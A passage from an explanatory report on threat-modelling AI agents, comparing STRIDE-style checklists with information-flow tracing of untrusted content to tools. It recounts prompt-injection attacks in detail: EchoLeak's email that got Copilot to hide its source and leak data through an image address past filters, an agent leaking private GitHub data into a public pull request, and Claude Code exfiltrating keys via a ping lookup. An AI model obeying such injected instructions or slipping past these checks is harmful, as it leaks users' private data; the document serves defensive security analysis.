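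*Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), by the security consultancy Bishop Fox, applies both methods to an agent that books business flights. In the simplest version, the agent only passes data between an employee and an internal store. Bishop Fox finds that an ordinary program doing this job would face much the same threats, so STRIDE is enough. Once the agent can deal with airlines and the company's approval system, the consultants turn to MAESTRO and find that an airline's response could carry instructions to skip the approval. They also imagine the agent booking the right day in the wrong year because the tickets are cheaper. This failure needs no attacker and has no obvious place in STRIDE.

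Bishop Fox points out that the same agent may be a trusted insider in one exchange and a potentially hostile outsider in another. The STRIDE table has only one row of answers for each component, so it can't record that an agent's trustworthiness changes with what it has just read. Bishop Fox blames STRIDE's difficulties on a related problem, that an agent can be a process, a store, a flow and an actor at the same time. This matters less in practice, because a process already gets all six questions.

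### ASTRIDE and the asset-centred method

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps the six STRIDE categories and adds a seventh, A, for attacks specific to AI agents. The new category covers prompt injection, poisoned context, unsafe tool calls and interference with the model's reasoning. If a team asked the new question only about the agent, the office assistant's original list of 105 questions would grow to 106.

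Bandara and colleagues also automate the listing of threats. The analyst supplies a diagram of the system. Three models that can read images each use it to list threats to the system's components, and a separate reasoning model merges their lists. The analyst then checks the result.

The researchers call their results accurate but give little evidence. They fine-tuned the image models on about 1,200 synthetic records, and they report a falling training error, with signs of overfitting, and a few example outputs. In one example, a model found one threat before fine-tuning and three afterwards. They do not measure how many of the real threats in a set of diagrams the system finds, or how many of its findings are wrong. The system also attaches each threat to a component, so the new category adds to the list of threats without changing the unit of analysis.

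Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues go further. Their asset-centred method starts from the things an attacker might want to read, change or block, which they sort into eight types:

- inputs
- outputs
- details about outputs, such as confidence scores
- datasets
- model parameters
- the criteria for validating or monitoring the model
- the results of that validation or monitoring
- hyperparameters, meaning the settings that govern the model's design and training

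They then replace the broad notions of confidentiality and integrity with finer ones. For confidentiality, an attacker may be able to inspect a whole asset, inspect part of it, infer something about it, or only monitor how often the system uses it. For integrity, the attacker may be able to make arbitrary changes, make limited changes, influence the asset indirectly, or contribute to it, which means adding data without being able to read the existing data. The ninth capability is withholding the asset altogether.

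The analyst goes through the weaknesses in an existing threat model and records which assets each one affects and what capability it gives an attacker. For third-party components, such as a rented model, the analyst records assumptions instead. Finally, the analyst compares these capabilities with what known attacks require. When a new attack is published, the team can check it against the same records without reanalysing the whole product.

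Capabilities also pass from one asset to another, usually becoming weaker. In the office assistant, a stranger can write anything in their own email, which is one piece of the input. This lets them add to the prompt, though they cannot read the rest of it. Because the output depends on the input, they can then influence the output, including the agent's requests to its tools. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues follow capabilities between agents in the same way when one agent's output becomes another's input.

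Of the methods here, this comes closest to following content through the whole system. Its drawback for a small team is that much of the vocabulary concerns datasets and training, which a company renting its model will never touch. "Influence over the output" is also a broad finding, so the team still has to work out whether the stranger could use that influence to send a contract to an outside address or only to spoil a summary.

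### What the lists are good for

The great advantage of enumeration is that someone examines every component. Hernan and colleagues report that in nearly every case the method revealed a design problem that might otherwise have been found much later, though they give no figures. In their main example, a system that collects sales figures, they searched at length without noticing that a salesperson could submit the same genuine figures twice to win a trip to Hawaii. A question on a prepared tampering checklist, about whether timestamps or counters protected the data flow, revealed the problem. For the office assistant, the equivalent might be a supplier's genuine invoice arriving twice.

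A list is also easy to divide. Hernan and colleagues suggest giving network questions to the networking team, who know the technology. In the office assistant, the company's mail team could take the questions about outside correspondents, the mail connector, the mailbox and the six flows that touch the connector. These make up 29 of the original 105 questions, and the team could answer most of them without learning anything about language models. But they would have no reason to look at the web fetcher, and Hernan and colleagues admit they cannot prove that components which are safe on their own will stay safe when joined together.

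Auditors can inspect the finished list, and each row can record who considered a threat, what they decided and why. Shostack reports that individuals at Microsoft had to sign off that a threat model was accurate and included all the trust boundaries. *MAESTRO*, a playbook based on the framework, matches its phases to parts of the EU's AI Act and to risk-management standards, but warns that this does not guarantee compliance. It also suggests that the full process is probably overkill for a single call to a model with no tools, memory or autonomy.

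### How the lists go wrong

Trying to list every threat soon produces more than anyone wants to read. In Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element*, a tiny diagram yields at least 18 threats, and the writer considers many or most of them meaningless. For instance, if a component is open to any caller, it hardly matters that one caller could pose as another. Sion and colleagues call the general problem "threat explosion", and Mbaka and Tuma's students found the work tedious. A bored reviewer is likely to give the hundredth question less thought than the first, even when it matters more, because the table doesn't show which questions are important.

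Scoring threats does not necessarily help. Microsoft tried a rating scheme called DREAD, but Shostack complained that it added numbers without defining their scales, which made guesses look like calculations. A team could instead follow Hernan and colleagues' advice and start with the most exposed flows. In the office assistant, those are the seven that cross the company's outer boundary, which together raise 21 questions. But this would postpone flow 10, which carries strangers' messages into the prompt, because it crosses only the inner boundary.

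The categories also overlap, especially in the lists for agents. Suppose a stranger's email gets the office assistant to forward a contract. Under OWASP's definitions this is both tool misuse, because the agent has abused a tool it is allowed to use, and goal manipulation. It also resembles one of the examples of identity spoofing, in which injected text gets an agent to send malicious email in a user's name. Similarly, Bishop Fox discusses the booking agent's power to alter approvals first under Layer 6 of MAESTRO and later under Layer 4, and adds that it would be tampering under STRIDE.

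Hernan and colleagues advise against getting "too hung up over the terminology", which is sensible for a team that fixes what it finds. Overlaps do more harm when a manager measures progress by counting threats, or when two teams each see the same flaw in the other's part of the list and assume the other is dealing with it.

The worst habit is to treat prompt injection as a single entry. A team working from ASTRIDE or a list of agent threats may write "prompt injection" beside the agent, add "input filtering" as the mitigation and consider it dealt with. The remedies Bandara and colleagues suggest in their own examples include sanitising inputs and filtering prompts. Some attacks will still get through, and their effects will differ. The office assistant's agent receives text through five flows and sends it out through another five, which makes 25 combinations of inflow and outflow. The single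 entry covers both text from a web page that changes the wording of a summary, which is a nuisance, and text in an email that makes the agent send a contract to a stranger, which could be a disaster.

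## Why every part can pass review and the whole still leak

Microsoft 365 Copilot works much like the office assistant, but on a larger scale. It answers employees' questions using their mail, files and chat history, and only people inside the organisation can query it. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security's Aim Labs found that an outsider could still extract private data from it by sending one email. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May, and details of it were published on 11 June as CVE-2025-32711, under the name EchoLeak. Microsoft found no evidence of its use in a real attack.

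### EchoLeak as a path

*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account of the attack. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack from public material without reproducing it, and identifies the defence each step bypassed.

The attacker writes an email that is worded as instructions to the employee who receives it. It never mentions AI, and Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions lets it through. The email is long and covers many office topics, so Copilot's search is likely to return it for many different questions.

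Later, the employee asks Copilot about one of those topics. The search puts the email into the prompt alongside internal documents, and the model follows the email's instructions. It picks out the most sensitive information in the prompt and writes it into the address of an image in its answer. When the answer appears, the browser requests the image and sends the data out as part of the address. The employee doesn't click anything and sees, at most, what looks like a broken image. The email also contains a request that the reader not refer to it, so Copilot does not list it as a source.

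Copilot also removed outside links from its answers, but its filter missed a less common way of writing them. The browser would load images only from approved domains, but one of these hosted a Microsoft Teams service that fetches any address it receives, so the attacker could use that service to pass the data on.

Here is the path again, with a check that each component could have passed:

| Step | Component | Check it would have passed |
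|---|---|---|
| The stranger's email arrives | Mail system | Access to the mailbox requires a login, and the message contains no malware |
| The email gets past the screening | Injection classifier | A classifier screens text before the model reads it |
| Copilot retrieves the email with internal files | Search | The search returns only what this employee may read |
| The model puts private data into an image address | Language model | Only signed-in employees can query it |
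| The address stays in the answer | Link filter | The filter removes outside links |
| The browser requests the image | Chat page | The page loads images only from approved domains |
| Teams forwards the request | Teams service | The service belongs to Microsoft and fetches the address it receives, as intended |

Ravia counts three distinct vulnerabilities in the main chain. A link filter that misses a standard way of writing links has a bug, and testing the filter alone could have found it. A reviewer of the approved domains could also have asked whether any of them would forward a request. Schneider therefore understates the components' faults in *Every Component Passed Review*, a set of conference slides, by putting a tick beside four of the components in a system like this and concluding that what went wrong "wasn't a bug".

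Neither of those faults explains why a stranger's email could direct the model to an employee's private data. A better filter would have closed this route, but the stranger could have looked for another. Ravia calls the central problem an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data without the user's consent.

### The GitHub case

A case from the month before does not depend on a faulty component. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes a programmer who connects an agent to GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, through GitHub's own MCP server. The programmer has one public repository and several private ones. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on the public repository, and an attacker posts one containing instructions for the agent.

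The programmer then asks the agent to look at the open issues. The agent reads the attacker's issue, collects information from the private repositories and puts it into a pull request (a proposed change to the code) on the public repository, where anyone can see it. When Invariant Labs demonstrated this on a test account with Claude 4 Opus, the agent published the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America. By default, the program running the agent asks the user to confirm each tool call, but Invariant Labs observe that many users choose to allow every call.

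Each tool worked correctly. The agent was using the owner's account, and the owner has the right to read issues, open private repositories and create pull requests. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* also reports that the attack used no bug in the server. Invariant Labs' description of the problem as "architectural" fits, although the company has a reason to call it that because it sells software for finding such problems.

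The company argued that GitHub could not solve the problem by changing the server alone. In August, GitHub (2025) partly addressed it by scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for secrets such as access tokens. The scan could stop an agent from publishing a password, but it would probably have missed the leak in the demonstration because a salary is not a credential.

Invariant Labs proposed a rule that limits an agent to one repository per session. To apply it, a program has to compare each tool call with the earlier ones. A reviewer who examined only the pull request tool would have no reason to write this rule, because the tool is dangerous only after the agent has read something private.

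### The argument in three premises

Both cases support a general argument against relying on per-component enumeration:

1. Each check concerns one part of the system.
2. The property that the company wants concerns a path. Nothing a stranger writes should cause private data to reach an outsider.
3. A system can pass every check on its parts and still contain a path that breaks this property.

It follows that a finished list, with a satisfactory answer in every row, does not show that the system is safe from leaks.

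The first premise is true of STRIDE per element by design, and STRIDE per interaction still covers only one step of a path at a time. The second holds for the office assistant, which is supposed to read strangers' emails, open the company's files and write to people outside. A leak occurs only when a stranger's email causes the assistant to open files and write to someone outside.

The third premise is more open to dispute. EchoLeak and the GitHub case are examples of it, but someone could reply that the reviewers should have checked the parts more strictly. Theoretical work from the 1980s is relevant to this objection because it covers what happens when every part passes an extremely strict check.

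### Two secure systems can make an insecure one

The strict check is called noninterference, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in *Security Policies and Security Models* (1982). One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees.

Suppose the first group, *G*, handles secrets, and *u* is any member of the public. Take any sequence of commands, *w*, and then remove every command that came from *G*. Noninterference requires that, for every *w* and every *u*,

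what *u* sees after *w* = what *u* sees after *w* without *G*'s commands.

This requirement is much stricter than a permission check. A program that never shows a secret file to the public would still fail it if the length of a public report depended on the file's contents.

Goguen and Meseguer's definition applies to systems whose inputs determine their outputs. Later researchers extended it to less predictable systems by requiring that a public observer can never rule out any sequence of secret inputs. *Noninterference and the composability of security properties* (McCullough, 1988) showed that joining two systems that each meet this requirement can produce a system that does not.

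Brackin, Foley and colleagues (1996), in *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment*, a report that McCullough co-wrote, explain his example. It goes like this:

1. System A receives secret signals and also sends some out, at unpredictable times. When it stops, it announces publicly whether the total number of secret signals, in and out, was odd or even.
2. On its own, A is secure. An observer who sees "odd" learns nothing about the incoming signals, because A may have sent one extra signal of its own.
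3. System B behaves the same way, but stops when A tells it to. It is also secure on its own.
4. An engineer connects them, so that each system's outgoing secret signals go into the other. Every signal between them now counts once in A's total and once in B's.
5. If no secret signals come from anywhere else, the two totals must be equal. So if A announces "odd" and B announces "even", the observer knows that at least one secret signal came from outside.

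The observer could not have learned this from either system alone. The leak is tiny, but Brackin and colleagues note that it is not hard to combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one.

This result has limits. Noninterference survives the joining of systems when their inputs completely determine their outputs, but an agent is usually less predictable because a language model normally generates its words partly at random. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) also proved that noninterference survives if there is no feedback, meaning that none of a system's output returns to it as input.

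*Multilevel Security*, a textbook chapter, has a neat example of what feedback can do. A device encrypts two secret inputs, *H*₁ and *H*₂, by combining them with a string of random bits, *R*. It uses an operation called XOR (⊕), in which combining something with the same value twice leaves it unchanged. The public output is

*L* = *H*₁ ⊕ *H*₂ ⊕ *R*.

The device also sends *R* out on a secret channel. To the public, *L* looks random, so the device is secure. But if somebody connects the secret channel back to the second input, then *H*₂ = *R* and

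*L* = *H*₁ ⊕ *R* ⊕ *R* = *H*₁.

The first secret now appears in public, although the device has not changed. An agent has feedback on every pass through its loop because each tool result goes back into the prompt.

The problem extends beyond old military systems. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* shows that a form of noninterference that several practical programming tools enforce can fail when two secure programs run side by side.

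Some local checks can guarantee a property of the whole system. Brackin and colleagues describe a stricter property, restrictiveness, which the whole system has if every part has it. Roughly, it means that a secret input must not change anything on which later public behaviour depends. The third premise is therefore true of ordinary checks, but not of every possible check.

The office assistant's agent could not pass this test and still do its job. If a supplier asks when a payment is due, and the user tells the assistant to look up the date and reply, the reply has to depend on a private file. The agent would also fail plain noninterference, so McCullough's result does not directly explain EchoLeak, where the model was never secure in this sense. The result does show that checking each part more strictly may not be enough. The answers to the 105 STRIDE questions, which mostly concern logins,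 permissions and encryption, are much weaker evidence than a proof of noninterference.

### What a careful analyst would catch

In STRIDE's defence, a careful analyst working through its table could have described the start of EchoLeak before anyone discovered it. Strangers write some of the text that reaches the agent, so the analyst would mark that flow as open to tampering. That text can make the agent use the employee's access rights, so the analyst would also mark the agent as open to elevation of privilege.

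The discoverers' account supports this reply. Ravia compares the email to a program with few privileges that uses a more privileged program to reach protected data, which is elevation of privilege in the ordinary sense. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, likewise files EchoLeak under injection, a long-established class of software weakness.

Willison (2025), who coined the term "lethal trifecta" for an agent's combined access to private data, untrusted content and outward communication, described EchoLeak as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. An analyst who had read about any of them would have known to ask about links in the model's answers.

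Schneider argues that an EchoLeak-style attack looks compliant if the reviewer applies STRIDE to each component separately. In his example, the model passes because only authorised people can query it and users get no extra privileges directly. A careful analyst would find that answer incomplete, because an outsider can influence the model without querying it. STRIDE can therefore find this kind of threat, and Schneider thinks it would catch the attack if the reviewer applied it to the whole path.

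Elevation of privilege is the better supported of the two entries. A team could reasonably say that nobody has tampered with the stranger's email, because it reaches the agent exactly as the stranger wrote it. The office assistant's team said the same about web pages.

### The same reply, tried on the office assistant

Suppose the office assistant's team has such an analyst, who adds this row: "Elevation of privilege, agent: an email or web page from a stranger could make the agent act with the user's authority." The row is correct and important. The team now knows the threat exists and can't claim the agent is safe just because strangers can't log in.

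But the row does not tell them which actions the stranger could cause. Imagine an email that gets the agent to look for a contract. The email travels from the stranger to the agent (6, 8, 9, 10), and the agent asks file search for the contract and receives it (12, 14, 13). The contract is now in the prompt, and there are three ways for it to leave the company:

- The agent emails it to the stranger (11, 7).
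- The agent puts its text into a web address and asks the web fetcher to retrieve the page (15, 17).
- The agent puts its text into the address of an image, and the chat window requests the image (4, 5).

The team's list already has a question about information disclosure for each of these flows. For flows that leave the company, the team would naturally answer that the connection is encrypted. Even if it is, encryption only stops people from reading the data on the way, so it does not help when the stranger is at the other end of the connection.

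The row also does not tell the team which control would stop the leak. Here are four that they might consider:

| Control | Email | Web address | Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user confirms each email before it goes out | Closed, if the user notices the problem | Open | Open |
| The web fetcher opens only approved sites | Open | Closed, unless an approved site forwards requests | Open |
| The chat window loads no outside images | Open | Open | Closed |
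| No session combines strangers' text with private data | Closed | Closed | Closed |

All four are reasonable responses to "elevation of privilege, agent". A team thinking mainly about email might choose the first, mark the row as dealt with and leave two routes open. The fourth closes all three routes, provided that the agent's memory does not carry a stranger's text into a later session, but it also prevents the assistant from using the company's files to answer a supplier's question. The team can judge whether to accept that loss only if it knows which routes the less restrictive controls would leave open.

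Reddy and Gujral attempt this kind of comparison for EchoLeak, setting eight controls against six stages of the attack. They expect four to stop data from leaving without a click: a list of permitted addresses, strict rules about what the page can load, a proxy that accepts only signed image addresses, and human approval. They expect the other four, including a rule that makes Copilot use only internal sources by default, to fail at that stage.

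Their judgements are theoretical and not entirely consistent. Elsewhere they write that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses unknown outsiders' emails to answer questions about internal projects. Copilot already had a list of permitted image domains, but it failed because one of those domains would forward requests. Even so, the comparison shows a designer where along the path each control is supposed to work, which a row in a STRIDE table does not.

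A good analyst using STRIDE would look beyond a single row and ask what the agent can read, which tools it can call and where each tool can send data. But none of the 105 questions covers this step, and Hernan and colleagues advised analysts to avoid getting caught up in what one threat leads to. An analyst who still traces the path from the stranger's email to the contract, and then to each way data can leave the company, is doing whole-system analysis.

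## Tracing untrusted content to the actions it can reach

An analyst who traces a stranger's email by hand may still overlook a route. To trace content more systematically, the team labels each piece with who could have written it and who may read it, then carries those labels along the arrows of the data flow diagram to every action the agent can take.

The method suits the attacks that researchers have found so far. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) examines eleven attacks on real agents against five security principles. Control over where information flows is the only principle that all eleven attacks violated. The researchers picked the attacks, so this does not show how common such failures are, but the affected products range from Microsoft's Copilot to several coding agents.

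The procedure has five steps:

1. List the sources, meaning the places from which content enters the model's context.
2. Give each source a trust label and a secrecy label.
3. List the sinks, meaning the actions and outputs through which the agent affects something outside the model.
4. Carry the labels from the sources through the agent to the sinks, and repeat until no label changes.
5. Read off which sinks untrusted content can reach, and which of those can also carry private data out of the company.

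### Labelling the sources

The office assistant has five sources, one for each flow into the agent:

| Source | Flow | Who can write it | Trust | Secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 3 | The user | Trusted | Private |
| Mail | 10 | Anyone who has the user's address | Untrusted | Private |
| Company files | 13 | Employees | Trusted | Private |
| Web pages | 16 | Anyone who can publish a page | Untrusted | Public |
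| Memory | 20 | The agent | Trusted, for now | Private |

The trust label depends on who could have written the content, wherever it is stored. Mail is untrusted even though the mailbox is on the company's server. *Agent-Sentry* treats attachments the same way. The label on company files is a guess that the team should check.

Each source needs one label for trust and another for secrecy. A supplier's invoice, for example, is untrusted because an outsider wrote it and private because competitors should not see it. Ray (2018) explains in lecture notes that using one scale for both stops information from moving between levels at all. The secrecy rule stops information from moving down the scale, where it could leak, and the trust rule stops it from moving up, where doubtful material could corrupt something important.

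### Listing the sinks

The office assistant has four sinks: sending mail (11), requesting a web address (15), showing an answer (4) and writing to its memory (19). The agent also sends search terms to file search (12) to get private files. This fifth outgoing flow is not a sink, because a search changes nothing and the terms stay inside the company.

Sinks are easy to miss when a tool's main purpose is harmless. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it ran `ping`, which checks whether another computer responds, without asking. `ping` first looks up the computer's name, and that lookup can reach a server the attacker controls. Text injected into a code file made the agent read secret keys and put them in the name that `ping`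 looked up.

A team should therefore ask what each tool is for, what it transmits and who receives it. In larger systems, the team also has to find all the tools. *Beyond Predefined Sinks* (2026) points out that agent frameworks can hide them behind plugins, handoffs between agents and functions that the program registers at runtime. A standard list of dangerous functions will not include tools written by the company's own developers.

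### The rule for combining labels

The agent mixes content from several sources, so the team needs a rule for labelling the result. If an output *o* depends on inputs *i*₁, *i*₂, …, *i*ₙ, then

trust(*o*) = the lowest of trust(*i*₁), …, trust(*i*ₙ)

secrecy(*o*) = the highest of secrecy(*i*₁), …, secrecy(*i*ₙ).

If the assistant writes a summary from an untrusted, public web page and a trusted, private file, the summary is untrusted and private.

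The secrecy half comes from *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976). A lattice is an ordering in which any two labels have a least upper bound, which is the lowest label that is at least as high as both. Denning gives any result that combines two inputs the least upper bound of their labels. The result may go only to destinations where information with that label is allowed.

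With just "public" and "private", the least upper bound is the higher of the two. The lattice becomes more useful when the labels are more detailed. *Flowsh* (2026) applies flow rules to an agent's commands, and its secrecy labels can be sets of people who may read something. Combining two labels keeps only the people in both sets. If the user and a supplier may read an invoice, and the user and the accounts team may read a budget, then only the user may read a text that draws on both.

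Biba's integrity model, also from the 1970s, reverses the order to cover trust. In one version, a program's trust level drops to that of the least trusted thing it has read and can't recover until the program restarts. A program may therefore lose permission to change things it needs to change because of what it has read, and agents have the same problem.

Denning also showed that information can flow without anyone copying it. Take the instruction

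if *a* = 0 then *b* := 0

and suppose that *b* starts at 1. Anyone who sees *b* afterwards knows whether *a* was 0, even though the program never copied *a*. This is true even if *b* stays at 1 and the program does nothing. Denning calls this an implicit flow, in contrast to an explicit flow, where the program transfers the data or something computed from it.

An ordinary permission check covers one access at a time and does not track where the data came from or goes next. Labels preserve that history, and Denning showed that if each operation obeys the flow rules, any sequence of those operations does too. The result does not cover hidden signals, such as how busy a program keeps the computer, which can reveal a secret.

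*Flowsh* defines two policies for judging an action once its labels are known. The trust policy permits an action only if everything behind the decision is trusted, including the whole context and the details of the request. The secrecy policy permits data to leave only if every recipient may read it. An email that sends a contract to a stranger breaks both policies if the stranger prompted the agent to send it, but only the secrecy policy if the user typed the wrong address.

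### Why everything in the prompt counts

In an ordinary program, a reviewer can often tell from the code which inputs an output depends on. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a language model, which processes its whole prompt together. If the prompt contains a stranger's email and ten company files, any of them may have affected any word of the answer.

Searching the output for copied text does not solve this. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) gives two reasons. Models routinely paraphrase, summarise and translate what they read, so the stranger's words may disappear while their effect remains. The email may also affect only the choice of action, which is another case of Denning's implicit flow. For example, a stranger might persuade the office assistant to send a customer last year's price list instead of this year's. The outgoing message would contain only the company's own words, even though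 the stranger determined which list was sent.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each model response the combined labels of every message and tool description in its context. They accept that this may be too cautious. Denning described a similar method for whole programs, in which a program could read only up to a certain level and write only at that level or above. This covered implicit flows without anyone inspecting the program, because anything it wrote was treated as if it might depend on anything it could read.

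This caution can lead to label creep, in which more and more of a system is labelled untrusted or private. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that label creep can make an agent unusable unless it has safe rules for relaxing labels. This is a serious problem for software that blocks actions while the agent runs. An overcautious label does much less harm in a design review, because the team loses only a few minutes checking a path that turns out not to matter.

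Designers can also stop the labels from spreading in some places. In *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures*, Brauchler recommends converting untrusted text to a safe type, such as a number or an item from a fixed list. For example, a separate model with no tools could read a supplier's invoice and return only the amount due. The supplier could still give a wrong amount, but could not get a sentence into the main agent's prompt. Brauchler insists that ordinary code must check the type, because a second model reading the same invoice could fall for the same injection.

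### The office assistant's 20 cells

Five sources and four sinks make 20 cells. Each one records whether an outsider can influence that sink through that source:

| Source | Send mail | Request a web address | Show an answer | Write to memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | No | No | No | No |
| Mail | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company files | No | No | No | No |
| Web pages | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
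| Memory | Once tainted | Once tainted | Once tainted | Once tainted |

On the first pass, mail and web pages taint eight cells. Two of those cells are in the last column, so a stranger's text can influence what the assistant writes to its memory. Memory then becomes an untrusted source, and the second pass taints its four cells, for a total of 12. A third pass changes nothing, because the assistant cannot write to the company files.

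The columns show that strangers can influence all four sinks. The "No" cells are less reassuring than they seem. If the user asks the assistant to email a file to a colleague while a stranger's message is in the prompt, that message makes the email untrusted, even though the request and the file are trusted.

The result also depends on the labels. If the company files include documents written by outsiders, four more cells change to "Yes" and the total rises to 16. Only the user's own requests would then be free of outside influence, and even those might contain text pasted from an email.

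### Twelve disclosure paths

The team looks for disclosure paths to find out which "Yes" cells could lead to theft. A disclosure path needs an untrusted entry, a private store and an outward channel.

Memory complicates the count, because an attack that passes through it can wait for a later session. Without memory, the assistant has two untrusted entries (mail and web pages), two private stores (the mailbox and the company files) and three outward channels. The channels are an email, a web address that the fetcher requests, and the address of an image in an answer. This gives

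2 entries × 2 stores × 3 channels = 12 paths.

In one of them, the user asks about a web page that a stranger controls. The page's content reaches the agent (18, 16) and causes it to search the mailbox (11, 9, 10). The agent then puts what it finds into an image's URL, and the chat window requests the image (4, 5). A team that looked only for malicious emails would miss this path, because no stranger has emailed the user.

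The same multiplication shows what a change to the design would achieve:

| Design | Entries | Stores | Channels | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As drawn | 2 | 2 | 3 | 12 |
| Block outside images | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Block outside images and restrict web addresses | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Remove the web fetcher only | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Removing the fetcher is so effective because the fetcher is both an entry and a channel. The last two designs each leave four paths, but they are not equally good. With images blocked and addresses restricted, all four paths end in an email, so the team could address all of them with one more control, such as asking the user to confirm messages to outsiders. With only the fetcher removed, two paths end in an email and two in an image, and the team would have to deal with both. The assistant would also lose the ability to look things up.

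These numbers rest on several assumptions:

- The company files contain no text from outsiders. If they do, there are three entries and 18 paths.
- The restriction on web addresses works. The approved sites must not forward requests, as the Teams service did in EchoLeak, or let an attacker see which addresses the fetcher has requested.
- Approved sites may still carry strangers' text, in a comment for instance, so web pages remain an untrusted entry after the restriction.
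- Answers contain no links that the user can click. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, counts such links as another way out, and blocking images would not close it.
- Every tool is available in every session, and nobody outside the company is allowed to read anything in the two stores.

The path count describes the design and is a poor guide to the likelihood of an attack. Reducing it from 12 to 4 gives the team fewer paths to defend, but it does not make the assistant three times as safe, because an attacker needs only one path that works.

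### NCC Group's matrix and its attacker test

Brauchler's work for NCC Group includes a similar table. *When Guardrails Aren't Enough*, the slides for his talk at the 2025 Black Hat security conference, gives an example with four sources and three sinks. The sources are a user's profile, account descriptions, a document database and the user's own conversation. The sinks are responses to the user, formatted text in the interface and a tool that writes internal settings. Seven of the twelve cells contain a threat. For instance, hostile text in an account description could leak the conversation through the formatted text.

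The reviewer looks for attackers who can put data into a source that leads to a sink they want to reach. Brauchler's cells therefore depend on who the attacker is and what they are allowed to do. In his example, the user's own conversation is a threat to the internal settings but not to the user's responses, presumably because the user has no right to change those settings. The office assistant's request row is "No" throughout because the user is entitled to all four actions. If the company added a tool for changing everyone's mail settings, the cell for requests and that tool would have to be "Yes".

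NCC Group also has a quicker test called "models as threat actors", which Brauchler proposed in 2024. The reviewer imagines replacing every model in the system with an attacker and asks what that attacker could do. Brauchler's later slides limit the replacement to models that have received untrusted data. This makes the test more practical for the office assistant, which can keep all its tools until it reads mail or web pages, provided its memory contains no untrusted data.

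If an attacker took the agent's place after it read a stranger's email, they could search the mailbox and files, send messages in the user's name, request any web address, alter the agent's answers and leave false notes in its memory. The team can draw up this list in minutes, without filling in any cells. But the test assumes the attacker has already taken over, so it does not show which source let them in.

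The unrefined test is still useful for failures that involve no hostile text. Brauchler gives the example of a model that shuts down a factory when it detects danger to life. If the model were malicious or broken, it could keep dangerous machines running or stop production all day. He recommends adding ordinary checks alongside the model for conditions that engineers already know to be dangerous, so that production can be halted even if the model fails to act. A table of tainted sources would not have revealed this problem, because every source might be trustworthy.

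### Labelled diagrams

A team can also leave the propagation of labels to software. Tuma, Balliu and Scandariato (2019), in *Flaws in Flows*, extended the data flow diagram so that a program can check it. The designer labels the data at its source and marks the "attacker zones", the parts of the diagram where an attacker might be able to read it. The designer then chooses a contract for each operation, describing how its output label depends on its inputs:

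- **Join** gives the output the most restrictive label among the inputs.
- **Copy** passes on the input's label unchanged.
- **Encrypt** makes the output public.
- **Decrypt** keeps private data private and public data public.

The program visits each part of the diagram, applies that part's contracts in order and reports any private data that enters an attacker zone. The order matters because one part may do several things. If a part passes on a user's location before the program has labelled the location private, the program will wrongly mark the outgoing flow as public.

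Tuma and colleagues tried this on four real applications. FriendMap draws a map of a user's friends and can post it on a social network. The program found one flaw, through which malicious code from the map's supplier could leak people's locations. In a hospital system, it found that an attacker who impersonated the record-reading process could obtain a list of patients, including their HIV status. JPmail, an email client, had no leaks, because it encrypts the body of each message and its designers intended the header to be public. For WebRTC, which provides voice and video calls in browsers, the researchers assumed that the attacker could see everything, and the program flagged every part that handled private data.

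The researchers report no false alarms in any of the four studies. This is a good sign, but they drew the diagrams themselves, acknowledge that their reading of the results may be subjective, and did not test whether other designers could use the method. All four studies also concern secrecy. The researchers say that trust works the same way with the order reversed, which is mathematically right, but none of the studies used the method to trace hostile instructions.

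For the office assistant, the agent would get the join contract and file search would get the copy contract. Tuma and colleagues' results hold only if the code obeys the contracts. Join is the right choice for a language model because it assumes that every input affects the output, so the team doesn't have to prove anything about how the model works. The encrypt contract needs more care. If a stolen document were sent over an encrypted connection to an attacker's website, the contract would mark it as public, even though the attacker holds the key. The diagram would therefore have to include the attacker's end of the connection, where the data is decrypted.

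### OpenAI's account

Sources and sinks also guide defences in commercial products. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) explains that an attacker needs both a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that is dangerous in the wrong context. In OpenAI's experience, the most effective attacks have come to resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people through plausible lies. To catch such an attack, a filter on incoming text has to detect a lie, often without knowing the context. Outside researchers reported one such attack on ChatGPT in 2025, and in testing it succeeded half the time when the user made a particular request.

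OpenAI compares an agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The company expects some customers to fool the worker, so a separate system limits the size of refunds. ChatGPT has a comparable control at the sink, called Safe Url, designed to detect when the assistant is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way.

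This puts the control where the damage would occur, whichever source the attack came from. On the office assistant, an equivalent check on the web fetcher and on images would cover eight of the 12 paths. However, any such check has to recognise private information in an address, which is harder when the model has reworded the information or revealed something just by choosing one address over another.

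### Two shortcuts and what they miss

Many people who connect an agent to new tools will never draw a diagram, but they can use Willison's lethal trifecta as a three-part test. An agent is open to data theft if it can read private data, take in text from strangers and send information out. The office assistant meets all three conditions.

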